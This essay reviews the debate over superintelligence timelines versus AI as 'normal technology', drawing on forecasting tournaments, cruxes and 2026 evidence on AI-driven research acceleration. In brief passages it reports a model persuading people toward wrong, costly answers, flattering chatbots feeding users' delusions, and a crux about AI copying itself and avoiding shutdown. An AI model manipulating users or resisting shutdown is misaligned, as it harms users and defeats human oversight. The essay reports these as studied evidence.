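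Measurements from 2025 fit the prediction but don't test it severely. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, after an adjustment for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval running to January 2028. A tie would still be consistent with the prediction, which rules out only AI doing meaningfully better than people.

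Todd found in October 2026 that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. This is weak evidence that people could forecast better, since purely random errors would have put some forecasters too high and others too low. But a single surprise can make everyone err in the same direction, and the pace of AI isn't a geopolitical question.

The second prediction looks weaker. In an experiment that Schoenegger and colleagues published in May 2025, people earned money for correct quiz answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding tried to influence them. The model changed more answers than the human persuaders, including when it argued for wrong answers and so cost the quiz takers money.

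Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that these people didn't know they were acting against their interests, and that the stakes were tiny. They already made a similar complaint about tests in which a model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Outside the laboratory, AI propaganda has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared in his 2021 scenario. But according to the guide, "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, took most observers by surprise. Nobody was trying to produce it, so it is poor evidence of persuasive skill, but it suggests that some people will go along with a chatbot even when it harms them.

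"AI as Normal Technology" also makes a broader prediction, that AI will far outperform people at only a few real tasks. This has become harder to defend. In 2026 AI proved famous conjectures and, in the TasteVal comparison, chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts. Speed helps with both tasks, but neither depends on fast reactions. However, both tasks give quick feedback and mistakes do little harm, and the argument about self-driving cars implies that AI would progress fastest on tasks like these.

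### When the developer is also the customer

The most important reply is that AI research avoids most of the limits on adoption. A company can use its own model the day training finishes, no regulator has to approve this, and a failed experiment wastes computing power without hurting anyone. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to over 80% in little more than a year. So slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is no reason to doubt that AI could soon take over AI research.

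Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems by improving its own design. They had left this argument mostly implicit in their original essay. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy, for example, requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them. Tadepalli similarly doubts whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel in other fields, and METR's measurements at Anthropic don't remove that doubt.

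"AI as Normal Technology" may overestimate how long the need for real-world experience will delay AI. An AI that needs five years of experience in hospitals and five in courts can get both in the same five years if enough hospitals and courts let it in. If it has to learn each field separately, lessons from one won't help in another, but the total time grows only if it has to learn them one after another. Five years, or even fifteen, would still be within the foreseeable future.

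Slow adoption is also not evidence that AI's abilities are limited. Edison's dynamos worked well during the decades when factories gained little from them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, since they expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Their account of adoption would still be correct if an AI became superintelligent in a laboratory in 2032 while most offices worked much as they do now.

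*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is a normal technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI can't be treated as normal if its capabilities advance as much as he expects. We can't tell from adoption figures whether they will advance that much.

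The comparison with electricity may also fail once AI is good enough, because an AI that could do any intellectual task, unlike a dynamo, might plan a factory's reorganization, write the software and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining barriers are often legal or political. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious. This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the economy but a much weaker one against superintelligence, because AI could become superintelligent even if other institutions didn't modernize.

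### How new breakthroughs count

Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September 2025, before the advances of 2026, how they would treat such news. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, which had increased interest in the normal-technology view. They found this strange, because their view had never depended on AI progress stalling. They wrote that "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" likewise shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. By this reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an advance in methods and doesn't change their forecast for the economy.

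The rule is consistent, and Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for declining support they hadn't earned. But if no result about AI's abilities can count against a view, we can't learn much from that view about how capable AI will become. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other worldview.

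In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They thought at the time that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it and that more fundamental problems remained than they had realized. By their own account, METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic is therefore more relevant to their thesis than any theorem. That acceleration doesn't amount to recursive self-improvement, since AI was mainly helping people and couldn't yet make the most important contributions alone, but it makes "nowhere close" harder to defend than it was in 2025.

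They would also like to measure AI's current abilities better. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs benchmarks on AI agents, into an early warning system that identifies when agents have become able to transform a particular field. They think this ability is necessary for a transformation but not always sufficient, so a warning would give them a chance to test their claims about the other barriers.

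### Direction, speed and scale

Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* is surprisingly hard to find, and that anyone who mixes the two risks inconsistency. If their view is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong. Dan Williams nevertheless defends a position between the two, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", and counts both Narayanan and Pinker as responsible sceptics.

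A responsible sceptic, as Williams uses the term, doesn't dismiss today's models as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall. Nor does he assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never reproduce. He can then accept the direction of each of the proponents' claims while doubting its speed and scale:

| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
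|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does more and more of the work of improving AI | It does most of that work within a few years, and progress speeds up dramatically |
| Superintelligence | AI surpasses people at more and more tasks | It quickly becomes far better at virtually all of them |
| Transformation | AI changes the economy and society | It packs perhaps a century of technological progress into a decade |

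Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics' reasons but knows of none that is decisive. He thinks they show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual than proponents expect. They identify things that hold AI back, such as slow experiments and cautious institutions, but nobody has measured these well enough to rule out a fast outcome. With reasonable inputs, the formula from Cunningham and his co-authors gives a feedback loop anywhere from far too weak to sustain itself to strong enough to do so.

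Doubts about the speed of progress must be large to make superintelligence unlikely in the foreseeable future. Suppose a proponent expects it in two years, at the end of 2028. A sceptic who thinks it will take three times as long still expects it by the end of 2032. Five times as long would mean 2036, and ten times 2046. Doubts about scale are more damaging, because an AI that stayed worse than people at many important tasks wouldn't be a superintelligence, however soon it arrived.

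People who agree about the direction of AI progress may still disagree about how much work is left. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, compares the Riemann proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the early stages of enrichment take the most effort, so a producer at 15% has already done most of the work. AI may be in a similar position, or it may have done the easy part first, with the fields where progress is slower still to come.

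Williams writes that "persuasive arguments" support the superintelligence perspective, yet he remains sceptical of it. These positions are consistent if he means that the arguments deserve to be taken seriously. He concedes that the proponents' case is plausible, but it hasn't persuaded him in the stricter sense of leading him to think the conclusion likely. He hasn't shown that other people are wrong to be persuaded, since someone with a higher prior could reasonably conclude from the same trends that superintelligence is likely. He also thinks the chance that the proponents are right should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

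Sceptics of this kind can still give quite high probabilities to an intelligence explosion soon. Williams cites an interview with Ege Erdil as an example of such scepticism. Erdil has since discussed the question with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Patel (2026) reports their estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil thinks there is around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. A single result with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour would bring Erdil to even odds. His median for full automation is 2040, five years earlier than the date he once gave for the automation of remote work. Full automation isn't the same as superintelligence, but someone who expects it by 2040 disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the next few years.

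## Forecasting tournaments and what would change minds

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly about the next few years, so events should soon show whose forecast was closer. Since 2022, several projects have tried to get people on both sides of disputes about AI to state in advance what they expect and what would change their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months of 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages and encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write reasons that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

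The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and they mostly couldn't. When the institute published the results in July 2023, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity.

The institute has since scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

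| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the fair ratio is much closer to the ratio for a single result. The results also surprised the experts, though less than they surprised the superforecasters.

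The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

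In both groups, neither individual forecasters nor the median forecast beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This gives some support to extending AI trends a few years ahead, but the support is limited because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. According to the institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The institute did not ask them to settle whether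 superintelligence was near.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

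The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would move one side towards the other. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are hard to find, which is that nobody should expect evidence to move them one way on average. If two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happened can't narrow the gap between them on average, unless one of them overtakes the other. In this invented example, a proponent gives superintelligence by 2040 a 70% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%:

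| | Proponent | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Both gave the event a 50% chance, and it happens | 90% | 18% | 72 points |
| Both gave the event a 50% chance, and it doesn't happen | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| Proponent gave it 80%, sceptic 20%, and it happens | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Proponent gave it 80%, sceptic 20%, and it doesn't happen | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

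The average gap stays at 60 points if both sides think the event equally likely, but it narrows whatever happens if their expectations differ. A good crux is therefore an event that one side expects and the other doesn't. The institute found that different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

The two groups agreed that AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would displace people as the main force determining the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

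These sceptics accepted that AI would become very capable this century, but expected it to take centuries to take over from people. Some thought a "long tail" of tasks would continue to need people, or that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do this. The institute says that one of the main disagreements is over how long AI will take to far exceed people in all relevant fields, and that the sceptics' views on this need more research.

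### A pilot study of faster progress

METR (2025) and the institute later surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, asking more directly about acceleration. Respondents gave the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

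Participants then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. The experts may have expected AI to reach that level anyway.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The sample is too small to rely on, as METR acknowledges, and people don't always react to a real result as they predicted. But the finding suggests that these projects would do much more to settle the disagreement than most benchmarks. Both groups said that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would tell them little, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

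The groups disagreed about what even a threefold acceleration would mean. Most of the experts thought it would imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI progress would average three times its 2018 to 2024 pace over a two-year period ending before 2029. That looks low given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. The finding isn't conclusive, though, because METR used a different baseline and the two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027.

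### Who underestimated AI

In his October 2026 review, Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

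| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
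| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The researchers made their estimate in December 2024, so their median was wrong by 28 years. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought finding new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

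Todd made his formal forecasts as a member of the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The great majority of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have so far been closer to the truth about AI's abilities, so the panel's forecasts are now a weaker reason to dismiss their claims.

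Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly good. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total economic output.

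He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small rise near the bottom of a test may be a sign of much larger ones to come. Many other forecasters probably made the same mistakes. If so, the misses are largely one surprise, that the faster trend continued, rather than many independent ones.

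### Revisions during 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A model released in February already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least once. In March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

METR's November estimate for the best public models was about 40 hours. Cotra's January guess was too low, but with a month of the year left, her upward correction seems too large, at least for tasks METR can measure.

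Ryan Greenblatt also came to expect faster progress as the year went on. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Earlier, in November 2025, he wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. He did expect that by early 2027 AI might double the speed of research engineering and would usually succeed at tasks that take an Anthropic engineer a full day. Whether this was too cautious depends on the measure. AI has already passed the full-day mark in METR's tests, but OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the research tasks that take its staff two to four hours.

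Greenblatt had also said in advance what would change his mind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in its reading list his post about Anthropic's reported fourfold gain in productivity. In the post's full title, he wrote that he "would radically shorten" his timelines if the gain were real. By Cotra's rough calculation, AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. METR's figures imply that AI has raised the overall pace of progress about 1.7-fold, compared with the 1.15 to 1.3 he had expected for the year. If he accepts these figures, his own test implies a probability well above 30%.

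Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because he had expected something similar. He points out that six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and argues that anyone who now had to revise their view a lot had made a mistake before.

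A forecaster can make a large revision without having made a mistake, since events given a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict the next one should make it now. The AI Futures Project's revisions have gone both ways. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that matches the best people at virtually everything from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035. A year later, both moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

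### Why a good record is only partial evidence

People who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. Whether this makes superintelligence likely depends on what else they could have been right about.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the start of 2025 a reader gave a 50% chance to slow AI progress, 35% to fast progress that would stop short of superintelligence for decades, and 15% to fast progress that would lead to superintelligence within fifteen years. Suppose also that the advances of the next two years had a 5% chance of happening if progress was slow and a 40% chance under either kind of fast progress. The reader should now give 11% to slow progress, 62% to fast progress that stops short of superintelligence for decades, and 27% to superintelligence within fifteen years.

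The probability of superintelligence has almost doubled, but fast progress without it is still more than twice as likely. That ratio has not changed because what happened was equally probable whether or not fast progress leads to superintelligence. Only evidence about self-sustaining acceleration or about ability in new fields could change it.

The 2022 tournament is another reason for caution, because the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were about the near future and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. This doesn't support the idea that the best short-term forecasters share a view of the long term. But only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the result doesn't show that a record in forecasting AI is worthless.

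A forecaster may also be accurate about only one kind of question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong in direction, which he has conceded. Whether AI could soon become superintelligent is a question about the technology, so his technical predictions matter more here, but they were about AI that people were still building and directing.

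### Where the two camps agree

Evidence can resolve a disagreement only if the disagreement is about what is true or what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. The guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causal beliefs, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today, but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from its failures.

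This is encouraging, because people can test forecasts and causal claims in a way they can't test values. But speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so the claim that most needs testing may be one that nobody has stated. And Koçak and colleagues studied only what the guests said, which may not be what would change their minds.

In November 2025, members of the *AI 2027* team and the two authors of "AI as Normal Technology" published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the people involved had spent two days at a workshop that summer looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. The statement concerns "strong AGI", which can learn, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more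 cheaply. Both camps agreed that:

- AI might match or beat human experts on all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and AI would not yet be discovering new science independently in early 2029.
- Automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically.

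Two of these predictions already look doubtful, even though opponents agreed on them. The mathematical results OpenAI released in October are at least close to independent discovery, if mathematics counts as science. And METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled while people still direct the research.

The agreement about dates has broken down too. Lifland and colleagues now think AI may well surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views as much, the two camps now have a near-term disagreement, which they couldn't find in 2025. Events by the end of 2027 should therefore do more to bring their views together than anything they could have named in 2025.

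### What each side says would move it

The table lists the observations both sides have named. The experts in the pilot study and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration represent proponents, though both groups included people who do not expect superintelligence soon.

| Observation | Proponents | Sceptics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI is in use by about 2035 | The *AI 2027* team thinks this more likely than not | Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that their view had failed or was no longer useful | Both name it |
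| AI achieves recursive self-improvement | The *AI 2027* team expects it to make AI far more capable | Narayanan and Kapoor would think their whole thesis more likely to be wrong | Both name it |
| AI beats researchers at month-long open-ended projects | Experts stay at about 20% for a threefold acceleration | Superforecasters go from 8% to 18% | Brings the two sides together |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Experts think a threefold acceleration more likely than not | Some superforecasters remain much more doubtful | Same observation, different weight |
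| Testers look for AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 | The concerned group would worry less if they didn't find it | Sceptics would worry more if they did | Both name it, but for catastrophe |
| AI makes a company's staff four times as productive | Greenblatt would radically shorten his timelines | Narayanan doubts that more productive individuals mean faster progress | Opposite readings |
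| AI matches experts on current benchmarks | The *AI 2027* team sees some of them as important evidence about automating AI research | Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores don't show that real jobs are easy to automate | Opposite readings |

The two observations that both camps accept most clearly each have a practical drawback. The first is strong AGI in use, and by then nobody will need a forecast of it. The second, recursive self-improvement, would come earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls it the *AI 2027* team's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two sides haven't agreed on how to recognize it. AI already helps to improve AI at Anthropic, and a sceptic can reasonably say that this isn't enough to count.

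People could also disagree about whether the condition about strong AGI had been met. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and think that building it will require feedback from the real world. If an AI outperformed every expert inside one company but was hardly used elsewhere, the *AI 2027* team could claim to have been right, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say their condition had not been met.

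Month-long research projects are more useful as a crux, because AI could succeed at them before it was superintelligent. They also test research judgement, which METR and others have found to be a weakness of AI. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the projects, the human competitors and the judges.

### Results that each side can explain away

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government and universities. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas. Both groups could explain contrary evidence as a temporary departure from what they expected.

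For example, AI models of the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Others could say that the models would catch up quickly once they had better software tools. There was a similar dispute about the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. This growth may speed up the automation of the remaining tasks, or AI may just be doing the easy ones first and soon get stuck.

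People could have the same kind of dispute over long tasks. Cotra points out that most year-long software projects consist of many shorter tasks. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of AI managers and workers might complete projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Someone who expects rapid progress could see an 80-hour horizon as nearly the last step, while a sceptic could say that AI still lacked the most important skill.

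To avoid such disputes, researchers need measurements for which the two explanations predict different numbers. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much data AI needs to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated. If AI that is good at AI research soon becomes good at everything else, the amount needed should fall quickly, including in fields that developers haven't trained it for. If every field needs its own slow collection of data, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the amount needed should fall much less.

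They also suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and then to directing research. Full automation requires all four, but AI may show little sign of being able to direct research until shortly before it can do the whole job. How quickly AI masters the earlier skills could give some warning.
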